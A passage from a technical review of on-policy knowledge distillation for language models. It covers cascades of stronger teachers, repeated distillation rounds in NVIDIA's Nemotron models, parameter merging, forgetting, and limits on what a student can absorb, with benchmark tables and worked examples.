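| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 7.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.4% | 7.5% | 17.3% |
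| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.8% | 24.4% | 42.8% |

The choice of teacher hardly mattered for the 1.7B student under plain distillation, but with the new method the 30B teacher produced a clearly better student than the 14B teacher did. That is encouraging for a cascade, which aims to use teachers that would otherwise be too far ahead of the student.

Smoothing accounts for only part of this. The full method also gives each token some credit for the tokens that follow, and it splits each batch into 16 smaller updates, while the plain version makes one update at the same learning rate. When Xie and colleagues removed smoothing by setting $w$ to 1 and kept everything else, training became unstable and the final scores were much worse, so smoothing does seem to be necessary for the result. Removing the reuse of each batch mainly slowed the student's learning. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3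 for $w$ gave similar results, so $w$ doesn't need careful tuning. The runs lasted only 200 to 400 steps and the students were still improving, so it is unclear whether smoothing would also delay a plateau.

NVIDIA used the method for Nemotron 3.5 Super with $w$ at 0.2, but only in the second stage, after the student had learned from one round of teachers. The first stage used the plain teacher. NVIDIA's reason was that bounded penalties keep training stable at that point. In a cascade with larger outside teachers, there would be more reason to smooth from the first step after every switch, because the student and teacher disagree most then.

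*When to Follow the Teacher* explains why moving part of the way towards a better teacher can make a student worse. The student may copy a choice that works for the teacher but be unable to finish the solution from there. Suppose a student solves 50 per cent of a set of problems by trial and error. The teacher opens with an algebraic method and solves 90 per cent, but the student often can't complete that method and solves only 20 per cent when it opens that way. If the student moves a fifth of the way towards the teacher's opening, its success rate falls from 50 to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 per cent. A smaller step reduces the loss but still leaves the student worse off.

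The proposed fix weights each of the teacher's tokens by its effect on the student's expected final reward. The paper proves that small enough steps can't lower this reward, at least while the rest of the student's behaviour stays fixed. In the algebra example, the student wouldn't adopt the teacher's opening until it had learned to carry out the rest of the method. Unlike plain distillation, this training needs a way to grade final answers.

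## What repeated rounds of distillation have gained

Few researchers have published a student's score after each of several rounds of distillation. Where they have, the last round gained much less than an earlier one, and in one case the student collapsed. Besides the teacher's strength, the student's starting point, the amount of training or something else usually changed between rounds, so isolating a new teacher's contribution takes some work.

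### A cascade in machine translation

The most direct test is a translation experiment in *Evolving Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Neural Machine Translation* (2026), in which a student of fixed size learned from three successively more capable teachers. The scores are in BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a machine translation with those in a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The student's starting score is calculated from the percentage improvements given in the paper.

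| Stage | Teacher's score | Student's score afterwards | Student's gain | Recovery rate for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | about 28.54 | | |
| Teacher 1 | 32.78 | 30.79 | 2.25 | 53% |
| Teacher 2 | 34.32 | 34.24 | 3.45 | 98% |
| Teacher 3 | 34.51 | 34.46 | 0.22 | 81% |

Switching to teacher 2 seems to have helped a lot. The student finished its first stage 2 points behind teacher 1 and its next stage 1.5 points ahead of that teacher, so its size can't have limited it to 30.79. More training under teacher 1 might have closed some of the gap, but it probably wouldn't have taken the student so far past that teacher.

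The last switch is much less informative. Teacher 3 was only 0.19 points better than teacher 2, so there was almost nothing to gain, and a difference of 0.22 BLEU could be noise. The paper infers that a student can keep improving as long as its teachers do. That may be right, but testing it would take a third teacher clearly better than the second. Cao and colleagues also gained almost nothing from a third teacher when they trained small language models.

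Researchers have used longer sequences of teachers, but the teachers in each sequence were all the same size. In one set of experiments, Panigrahi and colleagues used 20 checkpoints of a single teacher, spaced evenly through its training. The first came after 5 per cent of the training, about halfway through the phase in which the teacher's loss fell fastest. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a general-purpose language model with three or more teachers, each larger than the last and each used until the student stopped improving.

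### Two rounds in Nemotron 3 Ultra

The best-documented case in a large language model is Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550-billion-parameter model that needed a warm-up before it could learn from its specialist teachers. NVIDIA distilled those specialists into it in two rounds:

1. Train the student with RL on a broad mix of tasks. Meanwhile, train more than ten specialist teachers, each on its own domain.
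2. Warm the student up and distil the specialists into it, sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain.
3. Train further specialists from copies of the resulting student. These are refreshed teachers, so they start with everything the student learned in round 1.
4. Distil again, using the refreshed teachers together with some of the teachers from round 1. The student's own RL checkpoint supervises any area that no specialist covers.

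All of these teachers were the same size as the student and were stronger because of extra training. To make the coding teacher, for example, NVIDIA took its general reasoning teacher, discarded every programming problem that this teacher solved in all eight attempts, and ran more RL on the remaining 3,500. This raised the teacher's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, by 2.4 points.

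The table gives the student's score at each point. The gains are simple subtractions, and the recovery rate covers both rounds together.

| Benchmark | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Teacher | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 86.4% |
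| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 94.0 | 90.3% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 92.5 | 51.3% |
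| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 16.9% |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 31.6 | 0.8 | 87.0 | 79.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 83.0 | 71.7% |
| Multi-Challenge (following instructions) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 63.3 | 116.7% |

A recovery rate above 100 per cent means that the student finished ahead of its teacher, which happened on two benchmarks. The rate can be misleading when teacher and student start close together. On Multi-Challenge they started only 3 points apart, so a one-point change in the final score would move the rate by 33 percentage points.

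The student's lead over its teacher on Multi-Challenge is only half a point, which means little. Its 4-point lead over its Terminal Bench teacher is more interesting. NVIDIA found that the student was much better than that teacher at the benchmark's data-science tasks, and suggests that it had picked up useful skills from the office-work teacher. A student with several specialist teachers can therefore surpass any one of them in that teacher's own domain. A cascade with one general teacher at a time offers less opportunity for this.

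#### How much the second round added

The average gain was 8.1 points in round 1 and 1.2 points in round 2. GDPVal and OmniScience account for much of the drop, but the median gain also fell, from 4.3 points to 1.0. In another table of reasoning scores, NVIDIA treats differences within one point as noise. By that standard, round 2 raised scores beyond noise on five of the eleven benchmarks, with the biggest gains on BrowseComp and Terminal Bench.

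Round 1 also included the warm-up, which produced much of the gain on GDPVal. So the drop in gains from one round to the next partly reflects a benefit that a second round couldn't repeat.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in round 2 came from better teachers. NVIDIA lists only one teacher score per benchmark for the two rounds. On Terminal Bench that score is 50.0, lower than the student's 50.8 after round 1. A teacher trained further from that student should have scored higher than 50.8, so the 50.0 probably belongs to a teacher from round 1. If NVIDIA reused that teacher in round 2, the student kept learning from a model it had already outscored on this benchmark.

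No control run continued with the round 1 teachers for as long as round 2 lasted, so the gains on some benchmarks might have come from more training rather than better teachers. A better teacher also doesn't guarantee a better student. On LiveCodeBench, the student scored 90.0 after round 1, the same as the general reasoning teacher. The coding teacher scored 92.4, but the student finished at 89.0.

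In announcing the model, NVIDIA credits this alternation between student and teachers with "continuous capability improvement". Two rounds can't establish that, and the scores point to quickly shrinking gains. Outsiders can't easily check the claim. NVIDIA hasn't released the intermediate checkpoints, so its developer guide covers only a single round with a smaller panel of teachers, and even that round runs by default on 224 machines with four GPUs each.

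A refreshed teacher is the same size as the student, so a developer who has only one could use it directly and skip the distillation. The method makes sense when the developer has several specialists and wants all their skills in one model. In a cascade meant to make a single student generally stronger, refreshed teachers are useful only if something else, usually RL, has made them better, in which case most of the gain comes from the RL.

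### When benchmarks peak at different times

Nemotron 3.5 Super, which followed Ultra in October 2026, also went through two stages of distillation. But NVIDIA didn't refresh the teachers from the stage 1 model, as it did for Ultra, so the second stage wasn't a second round in the same sense.

The two stages together used only about 56,000 student responses, compared with nearly a million in the 120 steps of RL before them. Even so, scores on some benchmarks peaked and then declined during the two stages.

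A round ends at the same step for every benchmark, so in any table of gains per round, including Ultra's, a gain of zero may mean that the student had stopped learning, or that it had improved and then slipped back before the round ended. Ultra's 1-point drop on LiveCodeBench could be a slip of this kind, though it is also small enough to be noise.

Super learned from a larger teacher, Ultra's base model, during pretraining. The finished 120-billion-parameter Super beats the finished Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, by 51.8 to 49.7, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 60.7 to 54.8. It is well behind on IFBench, at 70.9 against 82.9. Super also had new training data and new RL tasks, so it's unclear how much of its performance came from its teachers. But the result shows that a student can outperform a much larger model in its family on some tasks after learning from that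 model's base version.

### Repeated merging

In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence that repetition itself helps. They trained five specialist teachers from one shared starting model, three with supervised fine-tuning (medicine, law and tool use) and two with RL (finance and following instructions). Plain distillation brought the student close to the RL teachers, but its performance barely changed on medicine and tool use.

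Their remedy is to add part of each teacher's parameters to the student directly. Write $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the parameters of the shared starting model and $\phi_i$ for those of teacher $i$. The difference $\tau_i = \phi_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ is called a task vector. The student starts from an equal mixture of the $K$ teachers:

$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i$$

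Distillation then runs as usual, but after every 25 updates the developer measures what share of each teacher's advantage the student has recovered on validation problems. For each domain where that share is still at or below a threshold (60 per cent for the larger student), the developer adds $0.3\,\tau_i$ to the student's parameters before resuming distillation.

Suppose there are two teachers, and one parameter is 1.00 in the shared model, 1.20 in the medical teacher and 0.90 in the legal one. The student's value starts at 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05. If the student is still behind in medicine after 25 updates, the parameter increases by 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

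| Training of the student | Average recovery, 4B student | Average recovery, 1.7B student | Tool-use score, 4B student (teacher: 66.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 42.8% | 34.9% | 7.9 |
| Equal merge at the start, then distillation | 53.8% | 46.3% | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning warm-up, then distillation | 59.0% | 46.5% | 31.6 |
| Repeated merging during distillation | 86.9% | 76.0% | 69.3 |

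Repetition explains only part of this. Kim and colleagues also added up everything the 4B student had received from each teacher over the whole run, merged it all at the start, and distilled for the same number of updates. So merging in more of the teachers raised recovery from 53.8 to 79.0 per cent, and spreading the merges over the run raised it to 86.9 per cent. Merging everything after distillation recovered only 23.3 per cent, worse than no merging.

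A merge often lowered the student's scores at first. In one comparison from the same checkpoint, the merged student fell behind the unmerged one but overtook it within 50 further updates. On tool use, the warmed-up student started ahead of a merged one but finished behind it. A developer who judges a switch by the student's score immediately afterwards could therefore reject a good switch.

None of this applies directly to a series of larger teachers. Adding one model's parameters to another's requires the two to have the same layout, and Kim and colleagues' teachers didn't get stronger from one correction to the next.

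### A short second stage for the laggards

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, use merging as the starting point for two stages of distillation. Their main student is a 35-billion-parameter model for industrial use, with six specialists that had drifted a long way from it. In the first stage, called consolidation, they average the parameters of the student and all the specialists, then distil for 164 updates, mostly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't. A frozen copy of the merged model acts as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting.

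The second stage, refinement, lasts only 10 updates. After another merge that includes the lagging specialists, a specialist returns as a teacher if the student has recovered less than half of the specialist's advantage, or if the specialist's most likely tokens overlap too little with those of the newly merged student. In every other domain, the teacher is a frozen copy of the consolidated student.

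| Capability | Student at start | After consolidation | After refinement | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.70 | 75.47 | 75.60 | 75.73 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 62.20 | 62.90 | 61.63 |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.90 | 74.38 | 74.30 | 74.56 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.68 | 80.90 | 81.33 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 76.76 | 78.90 | 79.22 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.69 | 68.80 | 69.57 |
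| Average | 70.10 | 73.36 | 73.57 | 73.67 |

Liang and colleagues report that 10 updates of refinement raised recovery from 91.3 per cent after consolidation to 97.0 per cent, which amounts to a gain of only 0.2 points on the average score. Refinement raised general reasoning, the one capability that had lagged, by 2.1 points. It lowered business understanding by 0.8 points and domain reasoning by 0.9, but the student had already overtaken its specialists in both areas.

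Recovery rates from different papers aren't always comparable. Kim and colleagues reported that their method recovered 86.9 per cent, but Liang and colleagues got 94.1 per cent when they reran it with the same kind of 4B student and the same five domains. The rates differ mainly because Kim and colleagues compute a rate for each domain and average the rates, while Liang and colleagues average the scores first and then compute one rate. The second formula gives more weight to domains with large gaps, such as tool use, where the student recovered all of a 61-point gap. Applied to Kim and colleagues' published scores, it gives about 95 per cent. By the same formula, Liang and colleagues' own recipe reached 95.7 per cent after consolidation and 97.5 after refinement, only a few points ahead of repeated merging.

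### Losing what earlier teachers taught

The small losses during refinement are an example of forgetting, which is a risk whenever the teacher changes. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student that learns from several teachers over successive rounds. They point out that adapting to the current teacher can make the student worse at what earlier teachers taught. Their solution is for the student to aim for the smallest average divergence from all its teachers, and they work out what such a student would look like. If teacher $i$ gives a response $y$ the probability $q_i(y)$ and has weight $w_i$, the best student is

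$$\text{forward KL: } p^*(y) = \sum_i w_i\,q_i(y) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p^*(y) \propto \prod_i q_i(y)^{w_i}$$

Forward KL trains the student toward an ordinary average of the teachers' distributions, and reverse KL toward a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Each teacher's weight depends on how often it handles the prompt.

In the Canberra example, the weaker teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and the stronger one gives it 0.95. With the two teachers weighted equally, the student that minimizes the loss gives it 0.83 under forward KL and 0.87 under reverse KL. Both are worse than copying the stronger teacher. Averaging makes sense when the teachers have different strengths, but a cascade needs a different method because the later teacher is supposed to replace the earlier one.

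The choice of KL matters more when a teacher is badly wrong. Suppose a good teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.998 and splits the rest evenly between two wrong tokens, while a misleading teacher gives the right token 0.0001 and puts nearly all its probability on one of the wrong ones. The ordinary average gives the right token 0.50, while the geometric average gives it only 0.24. But Di and colleagues show that a geometric average can preserve more of a confident expert's knowledge when the other teachers are merely unsure. They prove these results for simplified settings, and real training may not reach the ideal student.

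Developers avoid most of the averaging across teachers by sending each prompt to a single teacher, as NVIDIA does. They also use a frozen copy of the student to preserve earlier gains.

### Rounds without a stronger source

Repeated rounds can fail badly when the teacher adds nothing new. Wu and colleagues had used a self-taught model to train a fresh copy of the original model, and the copy outperformed its teacher. They then tested whether more rounds would add to the gain. In the table, which uses their labels, M0 is the original 4-billion-parameter model, and scores are averages over six attempts at each of 90 competition problems.

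| Model | Starts as a copy of | Teacher | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | | | 18.33% | 33.33% |
| M1 | M0 | M0 with reference solutions | 19.44% | 38.89% |
| M2 | M0 | M1 | 23.15% | 44.44% |
| M3 | M0 | M2 | 19.44% | 37.78% |
| M4 | M2 | M2 with reference solutions | 3.33% | 15.56% |
| M5 | M2 | M4 | 6.11% | 21.11% |
| M6 | M0 | M4 | 5.19% | 17.78% |

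M2 was a better model than M1, but when each taught a fresh copy of M0, M2's student scored 3.7 points lower. As Wu and colleagues put it, a stronger student doesn't automatically pass on its gains when it becomes the teacher. Both teachers had the same design and size as their students, so a difference in size can't explain the result. But the gap is only 20 correct responses out of 540, and one run with each teacher isn't enough to be sure of the ranking.

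M4's collapse is far too large to be due to chance. M2 became M4 through the same step that had turned M0 into M1, learning from a copy of itself that had the solutions, but it lost almost all its ability. M5 and M6 then learned from M4 and ended up nearly as bad. Checking each new teacher's score before switching to it would have ruled out M4.

Wu and colleagues also reused the same 3,200 problems at every stage, so the only outside source of skill was the reference solutions, which the model had already learned from once. NVIDIA's refreshed teachers went through new training between rounds, which may be why Ultra kept improving, though slowly. Wu and colleagues' later rounds are therefore evidence about self-teaching and don't show what a student would gain from a stronger outside teacher.

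The initial gain was also smaller under more realistic conditions, when the models used an extended chain of reasoning, which they did not for the scores above. With this reasoning, the 4B model went from 61.9 to 63.3 per cent after both stages, and an 8B model went from 63.8 to 65.7 per cent.

### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments can separate the effect of a stronger teacher from that of more training. A fair test would train the same student in at least four ways, with teachers of increasing strength T1, T2 and T3:

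| Run | Teachers | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | T1 to a plateau, then T2 to a plateau, then T3 | |
| First teacher only | T1 throughout | That longer training explains the gain |
| Last teacher only | T3 throughout | That the student never needed T1 and T2 |
| No later teacher | T1 to a plateau, then RL alone | That any teacher is a hindrance by then |

The cascade has to beat the best of the other three. Suppose it reaches 60 per cent, the student that stays with T1 reaches 52, and the one that starts with T3 reaches 61. The cascade is 8 points better than staying with T1, but the developer would have done better to use T3 from the start.

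Every run should get the same compute, which is harder to arrange than the same number of updates. The teacher has to process every response the student generates, so a 550-billion-parameter teacher uses far more compute per update than a 30-billion-parameter one. The compute budget should also include training any teachers made specially for the cascade. If a lab uses most of its compute on RL for refreshed teachers, the fair comparison is with a student that gets all of that RL directly.

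The controls also need a fair stopping point. Wu and colleagues' two-stage method easily beat a student that stayed under its original teacher for the same 200 steps, but that student had collapsed by then. Against the student's best checkpoint, the advantage is less than one point. That comparison favors the control, because the checkpoint is chosen using test scores. Liang and colleagues followed the right procedure, giving every method the same budget and choosing each one's best checkpoint on separate validation problems.

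Later rounds of distillation have mostly raised the student's score by a point or two, so the test has to be large. On 1,000 questions that a model gets half right, chance moves the score by about 1.6 points in a typical run. A credible result would need several thousand questions and several runs of each kind with different random seeds. Researchers should fix the rule for deciding when the student has plateaued before training starts, and publish the teacher's and student's scores together at every change of teacher.

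Cao and colleagues have come closest to this design, with equal budgets and each single teacher as a control, but they didn't wait for the student to plateau before switching teachers, and they trained only on text that the teachers had written. Given enough compute, existing methods could be used to repeat the comparison with on-policy distillation, plateau-based switches and a third teacher that is clearly better than the second.

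## What limits how much a student can absorb

Later rounds of distillation tend to gain less than earlier ones, and a stronger teacher will help only if the old teacher was limiting the student. On-policy distillation trains the student on text that it writes itself, so it mostly reinforces solutions the student already produces occasionally. The student may also have too few parameters to hold what the teacher has learned. Changing the teacher doesn't by itself remove either of these limits.

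### What the student can already produce

To tell whether a student lacks an ability or has it but uses it unreliably, researchers compare p@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, with p@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts does. A student with a p@1 of 30 per cent and a p@48 of 70 per cent fails most problems on a single attempt but can solve most of them within 48.

*Solving Without Stopping*, a small-scale study from September 2026, tested its students before and after on-policy distillation. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the students were the 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B versions. One set of students had only been pretrained and learned from the teacher in non-thinking mode, where it answers directly. Two other sets learned from it in thinking mode, where it reasons at length first. These two sets were first taught the format in a short round of supervised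 fine-tuning, using either 5,878 short solutions from a public collection or 1,524 of the teacher's own. Distillation then ran for 142 to 212 steps on 13,597 maths problems, with no reward for right answers.

The table averages scores on AIME 2026, AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and 200 problems from GSM8K. Each model made 48 attempts at every competition problem and 32 at every GSM8K problem. An attempt counts as correct if any answer it marks as final is right.

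| Set-up | Student | p@1 before | p@1 after | p@n before | p@n after | Share of teacher's p@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking (teacher's p@1: 59.5%) | 4B | 42.7% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 92% |
| | 1.7B | 29.4% | 44.0% | 64.6% | 72.5% | 74% |
| | 0.6B | 4.8% | 32.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 55% |
| Thinking, after public solutions (teacher's p@1: 85.7%) | 4B | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 76% |
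| | 1.7B | 35.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% | 62.8% | 46% |
| | 0.6B | 23.8% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% | 34% |
| Thinking, after teacher's solutions (same teacher) | 4B | 33.0% | 64.9% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 76% |
| | 1.7B | 12.8% | 39.4% | 51.7% | 61.9% | 46% |
| | 0.6B | 5.5% | 26.2% | 39.9% | 47.4% | 31% |

In all 27 combinations of set-up, student and benchmark, p@1 after distillation stayed below p@n before it. The researchers call the earlier p@n a ceiling, but it is a loose one, since the distilled students reached only 50 to 87 per cent of it on the averages in the table. In five of the nine rows, one attempt by the distilled student matched the best of two to four attempts by the same student before distillation. In the other four, where the starting student rarely marked a final answer, one attempt matched the best of 8 to 15.

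The p@n columns are more informative because their scores changed so little. The largest rise was 13 points, and the scores of two of the smaller students fell. The clearest exception was the 4B student in thinking mode on AIME 2026, which solved 12 of the 30 problems at least once before distillation and 21 after. Otherwise, distillation mostly made students more reliable on problems they already solved sometimes. Problems a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of its gain in p@1.

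The smaller the student, the further it finished below its teacher, but part of that shortfall comes from not finishing. In thinking mode, the students soon stopped ending their reasoning. After distillation from the public-solutions start, 58 per cent of the 0.6B student's responses contained no final answer, up from 33 per cent. The teacher's scores did nothing to correct this. Along a typical response that ran on too long, the teacher never gave the token that ends the reasoning a probability above about one in ten million. Where the researchers could check, the right value appeared somewhere in 24 per cent of the unfinished responses, against about 4 per cent by chance. (The 1.7B and 0.6B students that had trained on the teacher's solutions had the opposite problem and marked more than 100 answers per response. Without credit for the extra answers, their p@1 falls to 25.6 and 23.1 per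 cent.)

#### Looking for newly solvable problems

A student can fail all 48 attempts at a problem it is able to solve, so Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used more attempts in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They distilled R1-Distill-1.5B from two teachers, both versions of the student trained further with RL, then gave each model 256 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Whenever a distilled student solved a problem that the original hadn't, they gave the original another 768 attempts and checked the solutions by hand.

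No problem remained that only a distilled student could solve. The original student could solve 73 problems, and the distilled ones 65 and 63. The drop may be partly luck, since a problem that a student solves on average once in 256 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in the next 256. The original also got up to four times as many attempts on the disputed problems, which biases the comparison against finding new abilities in the distilled students. Distillation did make the student much more reliable, raising its success rate on the problems the original could solve by an average of 23 percentage points with one teacher and 15 with the other.

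Both teachers were the student's own size and both students learned maths, so the result may not hold for teachers of other sizes or for other subjects. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight student-teacher pairs, and p@1 rose in all of them. In maths, p@1024 fell by 2.5 to 7.9 points in three of the four pairs and rose by 4.3 points in the other. In programming, p@n at the largest number of attempts rose by 7 points in one pair and 18 in the other, and on factual questions p@1024 rose by about 9 points in both pairs. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* also cites the Qwen3 technical report, where on-policy distillation raised p@64 in maths while RL from the same checkpoint left it unchanged.

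It may seem odd that p@1 can rise while p@n falls. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{p@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose distillation raises the success rate on an easy problem from 40 to 60 per cent and lowers it on a hard one from 1 to 0.2 per cent. Average p@1 rises from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent. But over 256 attempts the student was already almost certain to solve the easy problem, and its chance of solving the hard one drops from 92 to 40 per cent, so average p@256 falls from 96 to 70 per cent. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem. A student that matched such a teacher exactly would improve at any number of attempts, but training usually stops well short of an exact match.

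If each on-policy stage of a cascade raises p@1 but leaves p@n unchanged, each new teacher has less room to improve the student than the one before. If p@n also falls, an early teacher may remove rare solutions that a later one would have reinforced.

### Why rare solutions stay rare

Suppose the student finds the right solution to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the teacher scores 16 rollouts of that problem, the formula for p@n gives a chance of $1-0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6 per cent, that at least one contains the solution.

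| Student's success rate | 1 rollout | 16 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% |

It would take about 700 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 solution. In *Solving Without Stopping*, each student wrote one response per problem on each pass and made at most two passes, so the chance was at most about 0.2 per cent.

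The calculation treats a solution as a single unit, but the teacher scores every token, which makes a big difference to some rare solutions. If a solution needs ten choices in a row and the student makes each correctly half the time, the student succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. But it often gets the early choices right, so the teacher can reinforce those, and the student then reaches the later ones more often. Raising the accuracy of each choice to 80 per cent would raise the success rate to 11 per cent. If the solution instead depends on one idea that the student tries once in 1,000 attempts, there are no partial successes to reinforce. The teacher can discourage everything else the student does at that point, but it will seldom score what follows the right idea.

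There is some evidence that a few decisions account for much of the gap between student and teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026), a student wrote its own solutions while the teacher replaced some of the tokens. On problems that the teacher could solve and the student couldn't, accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent to 57.5 or 66.6 per cent, depending on the threshold for stepping in. The teacher on its own scored 82.1 per cent. So the student could write most of a solution itself once the teacher had helped it past certain points, but this doesn't show that distillation can teach it to get past them alone.

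### The HLE gap and teacher-written text

The same mechanism may explain Nemotron 3 Ultra's small gain on HLE, where most of the gap to its teacher remained. NVIDIA attributes this to the reasoning teacher's extra training, which gave it lines of reasoning that the student rarely samples. The student's attempts therefore contain little for the teacher to reinforce.

The teacher and the student both have 550 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. NVIDIA didn't report how often the student solves HLE questions over many attempts, which would directly test the company's explanation. HLE also depends on obscure facts, and on-policy distillation transferred facts poorly in the artificial tasks described earlier.

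If a student almost never writes a certain kind of solution, one remedy is to fine-tune it on examples written by a teacher. Unlike in on-policy distillation, the loss is then largest where the student finds the text least likely. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5. NVIDIA proposes having specialist teachers write fine-tuning data for the student before RL or on-policy distillation, but it hasn't tested this systematically.

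The results in *Solving Without Stopping* are only mildly encouraging. After fine-tuning on the teacher's own solutions, the 1.7B student's p@n rose by 10 points in further training, whereas after fine-tuning on public solutions it fell by 4. But the student fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions had started with a much lower p@n, and the two versions finished nearly level, at 61.9 and 62.8 per cent. Only the 4B student finished higher after the teacher's solutions, by 3 points. *Solving Without Stopping* used just 1,524 of those solutions, so a larger set might do more. Song and Zheng cite a study in which even several correct demonstrations per problem didn't fully restore the range of problems that a distilled student could solve.

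The student can also sample more widely. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it starts extra attempts from selected points inside a response. On the two tasks where the researchers compared the methods, this used 19 to 31 per cent fewer tokens than the same number of separate attempts. When the main attempt failed, at least one branch succeeded in 5 per cent of cases on a simulated shopping task and 43 per cent in maths. But branches come from the same student, so they would rarely contain a one-in-10,000 idea either. Extra attempts also use compute that could go to extra problems, and Wang and colleagues found that training on more problems consistently worked better than sampling more responses to each one.

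### What the parameters can hold

A student's size limits how many facts it can store more strictly than it limits how well it can reason. A student may work out the answer to a maths problem, but it has to memorise the year a particular bridge opened. If 500 different years are equally plausible, storing the right one takes about nine bits, however well the student reasons.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that a language model can store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold up to 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. At that rate, a student with 0.6 billion parameters could hold about 130 million nine-bit facts if it stored nothing else.

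Real models store facts inefficiently, so it helps to measure what they recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the founding dates of obscure places. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. A student a tenth the size of its teacher would therefore score about 16 points lower on these questions, and one a hundredth the size about 32 points lower.

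Li estimates that newer models gained only 0.13 points a month on factual questions over older ones of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions call for more reasoning, 30 models gained about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning into a small model, but they haven't managed the same with facts. A cascade that teaches reasoning may therefore be able to keep improving the student well after its factual score has stopped rising.

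The trend is an average over many models, and it doesn't fix what one student can learn. How often a fact appears in the training data matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the quality of recall with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma)$$

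where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, the Greek letters in the brackets are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two variables explained 60 per cent of the variation. So a small student can learn facts that come up often, and a developer who cares about a narrow subject can make its facts more frequent in the student's training data. Whatever the student stores this way may displace something else.

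A student may also store more facts than it can recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but fails to recall. The share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the 1B version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to 23 per cent in the 27B version. As the models grew, more of their errors were failures of recall. The strongest models it tested had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. With reasoning, that fell to 11 or 12 per cent.

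*Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning lets models produce facts they otherwise miss even after many attempts, and that weaker models benefit more. Distillation could therefore raise a student's factual score by teaching it to search its memory better, without storing anything new. This may explain the result for the two factual pairs that Ge and colleagues tested, where p@1024 rose by about 9 points. Their p@1 rose by only about one point, so the student still seldom answered correctly on a single try.

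### Methods that aim past the teacher

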